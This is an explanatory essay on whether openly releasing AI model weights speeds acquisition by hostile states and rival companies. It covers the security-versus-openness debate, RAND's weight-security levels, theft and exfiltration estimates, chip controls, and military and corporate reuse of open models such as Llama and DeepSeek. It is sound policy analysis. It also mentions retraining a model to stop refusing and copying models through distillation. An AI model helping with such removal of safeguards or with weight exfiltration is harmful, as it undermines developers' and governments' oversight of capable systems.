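# Would openly releasing powerful AI speed its acquisition by hostile states and rival companies?

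## The dispute and the question to be answered

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very big file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and for the most capable models this takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Once training is finished, the most expensive part is over, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it, or train it further for their own purposes. The developer cannot control what they do with it.

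Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders use the model, if at all, through a paid service, where the developer can monitor what they ask, refuse requests and close accounts. Some developers withhold the weights at first and release them later. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, 264 days after announcing it. The Chinese company Moonshot opened a hosted service for its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and put the weights online eleven days later. Both intervals come from *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical treatment of the choice between releasing and withholding.

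Many people call a model "open source" when they mean only that its weights can be downloaded. This usage is contentious, and Fortune (2025) notes that many dispute it for Meta's Llama models. Llama, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all have downloadable weights, but their developers disclosed different amounts about the training data and process.

Publishing a model's weights is also different from publishing its methods, meaning the algorithms, training code and scientific findings behind it. A company can publish either without the other. Someone who gets the weights can use the model right away but may not know how to build a better one. With only the methods, they would still have to collect the data and pay for the training run before they had a working model, and they may never get one. An argument about how much time an adversary saves by getting one therefore may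 not apply to the other.

### The two arguments

The security argument against release has three premises:

1. Without a release, a hostile state or a rival company must spend money and time to get a comparable model. A release removes that cost and that delay.
2. Hostile states and rival companies are among those who download.
3. Nobody can recall a release.

If all three hold, a release gives these actors a capability earlier than they would otherwise have had it, and they keep it.

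The second premise is hard to dispute. An intelligence service can use a public download page like anyone else, and licence terms bind only people who worry about being sued. The third is about as solid. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a proposal for assessing likely misusers before a release, starts from the premise that published weights cannot be recalled and that people can use and modify them without oversight. Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, because it leaves open how large the cost and delay would have been. Both are roughly zero for an acquirer that already has an equally good model. According to the same proposal, open-weight models already seem to match or surpass proprietary ones in some domains. If that is right, one more release in those domains adds little, while a release clearly ahead of everything else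 available could still add a lot.

The reply also has three parts, and people tend to run them together:

1. AI laboratories are too insecure to keep their weights from a determined state.
2. Theft gives the thief as much as a release would.
3. Secrecy therefore deprives mainly allies and small firms, who don't steal.

The conclusion is that withholding a model hurts one's friends and does nothing to one's enemies.

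The first claim can be true while the second is false. Suppose a spy service copies the weights of a closed model once. It has only that version, and it has reason to keep the theft secret. Other hostile states and rival companies still don't have the model, and a company that built a public product on stolen weights would risk a lawsuit. A release would give all of them the model on the same day. So even if laboratories are as leaky as the critics believe, they need a further argument to show that a release would change nothing.

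The third claim describes a drawback of secrecy, possibly a large one: small firms go without the model. That could be true even if every laboratory were perfectly secure, so it isn't evidence about when an adversary gets the model. Commey gives a more careful version. If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than the scattered people who defend computer systems do, restriction delays the defenders more than the adversaries it is aimed at. He says explicitly that this doesn't make release the better policy. A release also equips amateurs who had no other way to get the capability, and some losses from it may be permanent.

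### Where the positions come from

The debate about openness in AI picked up around the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, surveyed the discussion the following summer and found disagreement inside the AI safety community as well as outside it. Her list of contributions included a long paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which first circulated as a technical report (Bostrom, 2016) and appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017.

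Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run, because more people could use existing techniques cheaply. He worried about the last stretch before very advanced AI. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. A leader with many close pursuers can't pause without risking its lead. Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. A team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one, as may a team whose safety measure slows its system down, say by a factor of a hundred. He weighed this risk against the chance that openness prevents a small group from monopolising the benefits, which was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for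 existing. He thought the balance depended on whether one cares mainly about people alive now or about all future generations, and on the second view he leaned against openness about science and code in the late stages.

In the paper, Bostrom used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific insights. Developers who shared these methods would still differ in computing power and data. Publishing weights goes further in one respect, because it gives recipients a trained model without their needing the computing power or data used to train it, though they still need hardware to run it. Bostrom also does not discuss theft. He compares a world where developers share with one where they don't, and assumes that secrets in the second world stay secret. The later exchanges are largely about whether developers who don't share can actually keep their secrets.

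In March 2024 the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued on X about open-source AI. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, partly on the ground that it had stopped making its work open. Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, defended the company, and Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source. Khosla asked in reply whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project, and said that AI mattered more for national security because the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reproduces the posts.

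Andreessen answered by taking the comparison literally. If AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943, he argued, then OpenAI ought to have security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. He wrote that it instead had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese." Chinese agents could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, and he assumed that China was already getting nightly downloads of everything the American laboratories produced. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* that Andreessen concluded the government must nationalise OpenAI at once. Musk agreed that a state could easily steal the company's intellectual property.

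Andreessen presented the nightly downloads as his own assumption and offered no evidence for them, so his remarks don't establish that China had the weights. In a follow-up post he called every part of the scenario absurd and said that AI is mathematics, not a weapon, and that companies and independent developers should be free to pursue it. He was arguing that people who invoke the Manhattan Project don't behave as if they believed the comparison. That may be a fair criticism of Khosla, but it shows at most that the advocates of secrecy are inconsistent. Even if they are, and even if a laboratory is badly guarded, an open release could still help a hostile state acquire the technology a year sooner.

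The heads of two AI companies took up the matter that July. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world faced a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states, with "no third option" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He thought the American lead was real but far from guaranteed. The first remedy he listed was for American companies and the government to work together, as quickly as possible, on defences to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data, according to excerpts in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). He also wanted rules about which chips, training data and code could be kept in data centres abroad.

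Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which was then giving Llama away, also published an essay in the same weeks. He argued that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies." He thought it better to build a strong open ecosystem in which leading companies work closely with the government to keep a lasting first-mover advantage. Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, compared the two essays for the newsletter ChinaTalk and concluded that Altman thinks the United States and its allies can still protect their AI infrastructure from Chinese intrusion, while Zuckerberg assumes that Chinese actors are already inside and that the goal should be to stay a step ahead of them.

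Much of the disagreement is empirical. Both men regarded China as a threat and took theft seriously, but they differed over whether anyone could prevent it. Each man's position also suited his company's business. Chavez points out that OpenAI sells access to its models and has to protect them, whereas Meta earns its money elsewhere and mostly wants to avoid depending on another company's model. These interests don't make either man wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

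Chavez also noted that neither essay discussed China's own AI industry, which looks like the larger gap today. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, describes Alibaba and DeepSeek as pursuing mainly open-weight strategies, so published models now flow out of China as well as into it. American companies have changed course too. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. That summer Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source," in a passage quoted by Fortune. Meta resumed open releases in August 2026, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported, beginning with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card. According to Reuters, Zuckerberg used the occasion to call for lower American barriers to open models so as to compete better with Chinese rivals, and Nolan (2026), in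 *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that he criticised US restrictions that benefit foreign laboratories. The argument that secrecy hurts one's own side, which in 2024 rested mainly on the claim that China would get American models regardless, now also holds that customers will adopt Chinese ones.

### Poor security as a reason for better security

The obvious reply to Andreessen and Zuckerberg is that if the laboratories are easy to steal from, they should improve their security rather than release their models openly. Khosla made this argument in the exchange on X. He agreed that security was poor and wanted the leading AI developers to be given national cyber protection and required to have it. Altman's first remedy is essentially the same.

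A serious answer to this is that the necessary security may be unattainable in time. It might involve the measures on Andreessen's list, such as vetting every employee, watching them at work and hardening the buildings. These would be slow and expensive, and would change what kind of place a laboratory is. If a capable intelligence service can get in this year and the defences will take three years to prepare, a model finished this year is exposed, however well later models are protected.

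How far that answer holds depends on facts about laboratory security, but it has some clear limits. It concerns the best-equipped states, and a laboratory that can't keep out a major intelligence service may well keep out a smaller state or a competitor. Imperfect security is also useful if it delays a likely theft by a year. A developer that withholds a model and later finds secrecy pointless can still publish it, but publication can't be undone. Bostrom made a similar observation about research policy in general, that if it is easier to go from closed to open than back again, starting out open gives up a valuable option.

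The rejoinder is limited, however, because security only prevents theft. If a rival is four months from building an equally good model by itself, even perfect security would delay it by only four months.

### Speed-up

Both sides therefore need to estimate the speed-up, which is how much sooner an acquirer would have a usable capability if the developer released the weights than if it withheld them. The acquirer is whichever state or company one is worried about.

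The first of these dates is when the acquirer's fastest route succeeds. The acquirer might steal the model's weights, develop a comparable model through its own research, or copy the model through distillation, which means putting large numbers of questions to the paid service and training its own model on the answers. Commey defines the date in the same way and adds a few more routes, such as buying access through intermediaries or waiting for another company to release a comparable model.

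An invented example shows how this works. A developer publishes a model on January 1, and a state needs two months to set it up, so it has a usable capability on March 1. Without the release, the state's own programme would take fourteen months, distillation would produce a good enough model on October 1, and its spies would not succeed for two years. The release therefore speeds up acquisition by seven months, the time from March 1 to October 1. Theft does not affect this result. The developer's security could be much better or worse, and the answer would still be seven months as long as the spies didn't get the weights before August 1, because the state would still need two months to set the model up. If the spies would instead get the weights on April 1, the state would have the model running on June 1, and the speed-up would fall to three months. In reality nobody knows such dates in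 advance, so an estimate has to use probabilities.

Under this definition, a model is usable only if the acquirer has the hardware and the people to run it, as well as the file. A substitute only has to be adequate for the purpose in question. Commey gives the example of a model that can replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion by itself. The same release can therefore produce a short speed-up for one use and a long one for another.

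The time saved by an open release also differs between acquirers, which is often obscured when arguments refer to them all as "they". A state with a first-rate intelligence service and a strong AI industry may gain a few weeks, while a company with neither may gain two years.

How much a release would speed up a model's acquisition by hostile states and rival companies depends on when they would get it otherwise. The speed-up would be tiny if they would get it next month anyway, and enormous if they would not get it until 2035. When someone proposes withholding a model, a common reply is that others will get it eventually, which is very likely true but doesn't establish when. People who say this often mean something like next month, and they have a strong argument if they can support that with evidence about timing.

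A delay also doesn't have to last forever to be useful. When researchers find a flaw in widely used software, they commonly tell the manufacturer before the public. Everyone involved expects attackers to learn of the flaw eventually, but the manufacturer can repair it in the meantime, and a few weeks may be enough. OpenAI's 264-day delay with GPT-2 followed the same logic, since the company did eventually publish the model. Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time, and keeping a software flaw secret for a while protects nobody if the repair never reaches users.

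Bostrom argued that if the dangerous stage of AI development is still far off, research published today would have spread widely by then anyway, so publishing it does little harm. This is a good argument for openness early on, but it weakens as the dangerous stage approaches. In his example, the leader needs six months to finish the safety work. If a release cuts its lead over the nearest rival from eight months to two, the leader no longer has enough time for that work, even though the rival would have had the technology within a year anyway.

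A speed-up above zero does not by itself justify secrecy. Commey considers a state that already has an adequate substitute, so its capability is the same whether or not the developer releases the model. Withholding the model from everyone would then deny domestic defenders whatever protection it offered, and the state would lose nothing. Secrecy could still be right in that case, not because of the hostile state but to keep the model from amateurs who have no substitute or to prevent losses that nobody could reverse.

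## What published weights give a state or a company

How soon a state or company can use a released model depends on how much work is left to do. A developer can publish the weights, the software that runs them, the training methods and the training data, together or separately, and each saves the recipient a different part of that work.

A state or company that obtains published weights doesn't have to carry out the training run or repeat the failed attempts that came before it. It can also change the model, for example by training it to stop refusing requests. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration points out in a 2024 report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that customising a finished model typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one.

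The software that runs a model, called inference code, matters more when the model has an unusual design. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 handles long texts in a new way that caused difficulties for existing programs. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised code to deal with this for vLLM, a free program for running language models, and said it was working with outside partners to prepare the rollout. Someone who stole only the weights would have to write such software alone.

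Published methods save competitors some experiments. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on the model, its new design and improved training recipes made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model, Kimi K2. If that is right and a competitor could reproduce the whole gain from the report, it would need about 4,000 chips for a training run that used to need 10,000, but it would still have to obtain those chips.

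Developers use such reports in this way. A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), comes from a South Korean government programme for domestic AI. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), results published by the Kimi team in 2025 informed the developers' choice of 64 attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to each other. The developers got help with a design question without paying for the experiments, but they still had to train their own model.

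Training data would save a rival the work of collecting and cleaning trillions of words, but the rival would still have to pay for the training run. Knowing that an approach works also keeps a rival from spending years on one that doesn't. Rivals learn this as soon as a developer announces its results or sells access to the model, so publishing the weights gives them no further speed-up of this kind.

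### Running a very large model

Even if the download is free, the recipient needs hardware that can hold the model. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and the American chip maker AMD (2026) gives the size of the published files as 1.56 terabytes. These files are already compressed, with most parameters stored in about four bits each. At sixteen bits each, a common format, the parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes.

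All of this has to sit in the fast memory of AI chips while the model runs. K3 uses only a little over 100 billion parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word), because most of the model consists of 896 sub-networks called experts, and only 16 of them are used for each token. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts. AMD ran the model on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips, where the weights took up about 191 of each chip's 288 gibibytes of memory. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have about 1,130 gigabytes in total, which is too little, so H200 owners need sixteen.

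A user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, posted an account of running K3 on sixteen H200s. The first program the user tried, a version of vLLM, had a fault that made the weights take up 130 gigabytes per chip instead of about 98, and doubling the number of chips barely changed the figure. A second program, SGLang, worked after two repairs. The chips then produced 16.8 tokens (perhaps a dozen English words) a second for a single request, and 147 tokens a second in total with 54 requests running at once.

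That would be enough for an office of analysts but not for a national service, which would need 16,000 chips to handle 54,000 simultaneous requests at the same rate. A professional operator would need fewer, since total throughput was still rising when the user stopped testing and newer chips handle K3's compressed format faster. Moonshot AI recommends groups of 64 or more chips for efficient use. Companies that don't own chips can rent them, and the cloud provider Lambda publishes instructions for running K3 on sixteen of its chips.

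Once the chips are in place, the technical set-up can take only days. AMD published working instructions on July 27, the day the weights came out, and the Hugging Face user used the July 28 versions of the software recipes.

Absorption, the work of turning an acquired technology into something the acquirer can use, takes longer. Moonshot AI warns that K3 can become unstable if the surrounding software fails to pass its earlier reasoning back to it, or if it takes over a session from another model. It also sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. A bank or an army would have to test for these problems and design around them, which takes engineers who understand the model and staff who know the job. An AI company already has such engineers, but a ministry may need a contractor.

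### Open weights and chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, partly to slow their development of military AI. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the 2024 report, warns that open weights could let "countries of concern" avoid these controls. They could have models that perform about as well without investing as much in chips, because somebody else would have done the training. Companies there could spend the savings on products, and governments could move their subsidies to other technologies. NTIA concluded that publishing some models may speed up the military use of AI in these countries.

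This is a good argument about the chips needed for training, but a weaker one about the chips needed afterwards. A country with few chips can run fewer copies of a downloaded model and do less further training. In May 2025 a research laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, asked suppliers for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US export controls cover. It wanted them for research with a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model from DeepSeek and a 32-billion-parameter one from Alibaba. McFaul and Bresnick found the request among the PLA's procurement documents, as they report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to load Kimi K3.

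The saving also covers only one version of one model. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, points out that Western users of Chinese models control the copies they have downloaded but depend on the Chinese developers for the next version. A country that relies on American releases to get round chip controls is in the same position.

NTIA called the added risk to military and intelligence research unknown and did not recommend restrictions. After receiving 332 public comments, it found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It also wanted the government to track how long open models take to match capabilities that first appear in closed ones, a figure needed to estimate how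 much open release speeds acquisition.

US policy then moved further towards release. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models, partly because they could become worldwide standards in business and research, and left developers to decide whether to publish. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, so the tension NTIA had described remained. According to McFaul and Bresnick, the administration opened a way in December 2025 to license exports to China of the H200, the chip on which the Hugging Face user ran K3. A US memorandum on Chinese copying of American models through distillation also takes a softer line on open source, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai.

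### Military use

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions, which six Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described in June 2024. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that the team had started from a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and added 100,000 military dialogue records. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

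Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used in ordinary training, and doubted that the team had achieved much. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done the training on trillions of tokens, and adapting a finished model normally takes far less data. Her doubt about the results is still reasonable, since Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT can do.

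Accounts also differ on which Llama model the team used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 and date it to February 2023, while SiliconANGLE (2024) writes only "Llama 13B". But the first Llama dates from February 2023, and Llama 2 followed in July. The version matters because Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers before its weights leaked, so a team that used it may not have got it through a public release.

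Pomfret and Pang also found that two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, had used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming in airborne electronic warfare, and that another paper described Llama's use in police work. Meta's licence forbids military use and espionage, and the company said any use by the PLA was unauthorised.

Much more evidence has appeared since DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reports that in February Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. If the vehicle uses R1, the model must have been added late in its development. By the end of March, FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, was reporting that the PLA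 was openly using DeepSeek.

Procurement documents give a better idea of what military units want. In the documents that McFaul and Bresnick read, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek in a system for controlling a group of unmanned vehicles. A third buyer's request, from August 2025, covered translation, document writing, and the analysis of flight paths and images.

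Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's procurement site carries about 25,000 notices a day, so this is a very small share. A Reuters review in The Jerusalem Post found only a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen.

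A tender shows that a unit wanted a product, but not that the product arrived or worked. Evidence of actual use is more limited. In *Artificial Eyes*, Recorded Future, a firm that analyses security threats, judges that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but it bases this on the claims of a contractor that says it supplied the system.

Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent" and found that private firms, which do much of the integration, had won most of the contracts. They also report doubts inside the PLA. Evaluators complained of uneven response times, results they could not reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests on samples too small to support conclusions. Some analysts worried that open-source components might expose code or let an adversary tamper with the system. Experts at an army academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too big for small autonomous platforms.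 Cheung and Lau describe DeepSeek's V3 as a more compact choice that sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. DeepSeek published both models at 671 billion parameters, so someone, either in the original assessments or in later reporting, has confused the versions.

Even without published weights, the PLA would have had some access to American models. Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on the answers of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026) mentions in passing that OpenAI's open-weight models have also attracted interest from the US military and its contractors.

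### Companies and other governments

In December 2025 the Japanese internet company Rakuten announced Rakuten AI 3.0, which it presented as Japan's largest high-performance model and a product of the government-backed GENIAC programme (Rakuten 2025). It published the weights the following March. Users found that the configuration file named DeepSeek V3's architecture, and the technology blog KOCPC reports that the two models had the same number of layers and the same internal width. The blog also describes accusations that Rakuten had deleted DeepSeek's licence. Rakuten says that the model has 671 billion parameters, the same number as DeepSeek V3, and that it built the model by "leveraging the best from the open-source community" and adding its own data, engineering and research.

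A matching configuration file shows that two models share a design, but doesn't prove that they share weights. The Korean A.X K2 also has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, but a different total number of parameters. Rakuten's model matches DeepSeek's in total parameters too, and the company acknowledges building on open-source work, so reuse of DeepSeek's weights is the most likely explanation.

AI Singapore, a national programme, chose Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 as the basis for a version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages. It had built earlier versions on American models from Meta and Google.

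American companies use Chinese weights as well. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service. Sequoia Capital describes Western startups and researchers as increasingly dependent on four Chinese model families (Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek). They build products on these models and use the outputs to train their own. Price is part of the attraction. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) describes Chinese models as cheaper and customisable, with about 90% of the capabilities of an American model.

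By 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Kimi K3 ranked first among open models and third overall on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in July, before its weights were released, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, partly links China's emphasis on open development to its limited access to advanced chips. So chip controls may have helped produce the open models that American firms now use, and a Chinese developer that publishes weights also speeds up its American rivals.

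### From use to speed-up

Whether a release sped up any of these users depends on what they would have done without it, and for ChatBIT the dates allow a rough answer. In September 2023 Alibaba published Qwen-14B, a Chinese model of nearly the same size, and reported that it scored better on tests than the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was then two months old. If Qwen-14B would have served the researchers equally well, Llama 2 saved them at most two months. For the first Llama, the limit is seven months. The ChatBIT paper appeared nine months after Qwen-14B, so they may have saved no time.

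People who thought the affair overblown also pointed to the model's age. Meta had reached Llama 3.2 by the time the story broke, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*. This argument is weaker than the one from Chinese alternatives, because the model was newer when the team started work and an old model can be good enough for sorting intelligence reports.

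The comparison with Qwen takes the Chinese alternative as given, but Meta's releases may have helped create it. NTIA cites a comment from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture and training process to train models that performed about as well. If those laboratories would have needed longer without Llama, its release sped up China's AI industry, and the PLA gained through that industry. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models, and the PLA buys systems built on them. The resulting speedup could be much larger than two months, but nobody has measured it.

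Weights can take the same indirect path. DeepSeek made its best-known 70-billion-parameter model by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1. If the PLA laboratory wanted its H100s for that model, American weights reached the Chinese military through a Chinese company.

If there had been no open models, Rakuten would have had to pay to train a model with 671 billion parameters, about fourteen times the size of its previous one, and might never have done so. If only DeepSeek V3 had been unavailable, it could have chosen another open model, much as AI Singapore moved between suppliers. Companies in this position lose a great deal if every developer withholds its weights but fairly little if only one does. A developer deciding about a single release should therefore assume that withholding it would make little difference to such companies, unless its model is well ahead of the other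 open ones.

In July 2026, an American release would have given China something new only if it outperformed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. How much K3 owed to American models is disputed. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the best closed models overall, but the gap varied with the task. The model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On CritPt, a set of research problems in physics, K3 scored 23.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3. If those scores reflect practical usefulness, publishing GPT-5.6 Sol that month would have given a Chinese laboratory almost nothing new for command-line work and noticeably more for physics.

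## How likely theft is when the weights are kept secret

A popular argument against secrecy is that a whole AI model fits on a thumb drive, so someone will eventually steal one. A model's file size is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 810 gigabytes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion at about half a byte each, or 1.4 terabytes, though the published files are slightly larger because some parameters take up more. Shops sell thumb drives that hold one or two terabytes, so both models fit, but without compression K3 would need a portable disk.

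The large size of the weights file makes theft harder, provided that the developer limits how fast data can leave its servers and somebody responds to alarms. Copying K3 over a connection that carries one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, it would take six months, and by then there may be a better model to steal. A transfer of that size is also much easier to notice than a transfer of a few documents.

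A thief who has the file still needs chips to run it, and possibly software that the developer never published. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it wouldn't help China much. He expected weights to become far more valuable within a few years, but at the time he worried more about the recipe, meaning the technical breakthroughs that go into the next models. Employees know these breakthroughs and can pass them on in conversation. Publishing weights doesn't directly reveal the recipe, though, so the theft rate that matters for a release decision is the chance per year that an acquirer gets the weights.

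### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of how well a developer protects its weights use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND defines each level by the kind of attack it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
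| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable services | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The same intelligence service can appear in either of the last two rows, depending on how much it wants the weights. A developer at level 4 could probably hold off China's ordinary spying on technology companies, but would probably fail to protect the weights if Beijing decided that getting them was worth a billion dollars. People who disagree about whether China can steal a model may just be assuming different amounts of effort.

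At the lower levels, protection mostly means keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them, vetting those people and recording what they do. The higher levels require special hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs. RAND judged that no developer could reach level 5, the top level, with the technology of the time, and that doing so would take years of research, a lot of money and help from government security agencies. Aschenbrenner, who recommends RAND's report, thinks the top level would require data centres with no outside connection, guarded like military bases, and researchers who work in secure rooms and accept constant monitoring.

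He also wants the same protection for the data centres that serve customers, which is hard to reconcile with selling access to millions of people over the internet. A company could keep an unreleased research model in a sealed building, but a model it sells has to run on many machines, often in several countries and partly in other companies' data centres, and each copy has to be guarded. A model that nobody outside the company can use is therefore probably safer from theft than a closed model with a popular paid service.

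Developers disclose fairly little about how secure they are. Aschenbrenner notes that Google DeepMind, which published a security scale from 0 to 4 in 2024, rated itself 0. He estimates that a developer would need level 3 to resist a country like North Korea and level 4 to have any chance against a priority effort by the most capable states. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, it said the new measures should stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but it did not claim they would stop a capable state that specifically targeted the company. That protection corresponds roughly to RAND's third level.

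Security has presumably improved since then, but experts in 2026 still described the strongest protections as work to be done. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, hardware that protects weights in use came fourth, and a tamper-proof module to hold weights came eighth. Putting deterrence first makes sense if one doubts that technical protections alone will keep a determined state out, and Gekker and colleagues write that laboratories face threats from states that no single company can handle. The survey isn't independent of RAND's report, since two people worked on both. Several of its authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories. They disclose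 this conflict of interest and sent the paper to outside reviewers.

In April 2026 a group of senators wrote to nine AI companies to ask whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had a policy of telling the government about threats they detected (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). They also asked Amazon, which runs data centres for other companies, how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). The senators would probably not have needed to ask if the companies had already published convincing answers.

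### The case that theft is easy

*America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025 by the American consultancy Gladstone AI, concluded that existing AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage, and that many would be hard to secure after construction. During a long investigation, Gladstone interviewed people from intelligence agencies, special forces, data-centre construction and AI laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check it. The report also describes weaknesses, which can go unexploited for years, so its findings don't by themselves show how likely theft is.

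Aschenbrenner makes a similar case from the history of espionage. Intelligence services have, for example, got into an isolated nuclear weapons programme and stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. Russian hackers have read the email of Microsoft's executives. He thinks an AI laboratory with the security of an ordinary start-up is easy to steal from compared with these targets.

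Aschenbrenner's essay also contains a rough estimate of the chance of theft. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a crash programme of private security, China would still be likely to get the weights of a very advanced model if it made this its first priority. The expert thought that getting the probability down to single digits would more or less take a government project. This is one anonymous person's judgement, and it applies only if China makes the theft its first priority. Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese government probably hadn't yet grasped the importance of such models and so wasn't making its most extreme efforts. He thought private companies could probably defend themselves against more normal economic espionage, though they were far from doing so. He mentions trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away the essentials in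 an hour.

He also predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in the summer of 2026. Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones, as he feared, but they could have done so through their own research or through distillation, so it's hard to tell from this whether his prediction was right.

Several known breaches support the view that AI companies are poorly protected, although none of them involved weights. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public. In 2026 unauthorised users reportedly got access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had offered only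 to selected customers, through an outside supplier's systems. A letter from the Office of Rep. Latta describes this incident as "not model-weight theft". The users could put questions to the model but couldn't take its weights, and Anthropic could cut off their access. The letter treats the episode as a sign that restricted models become targets soon after people learn what they can do.

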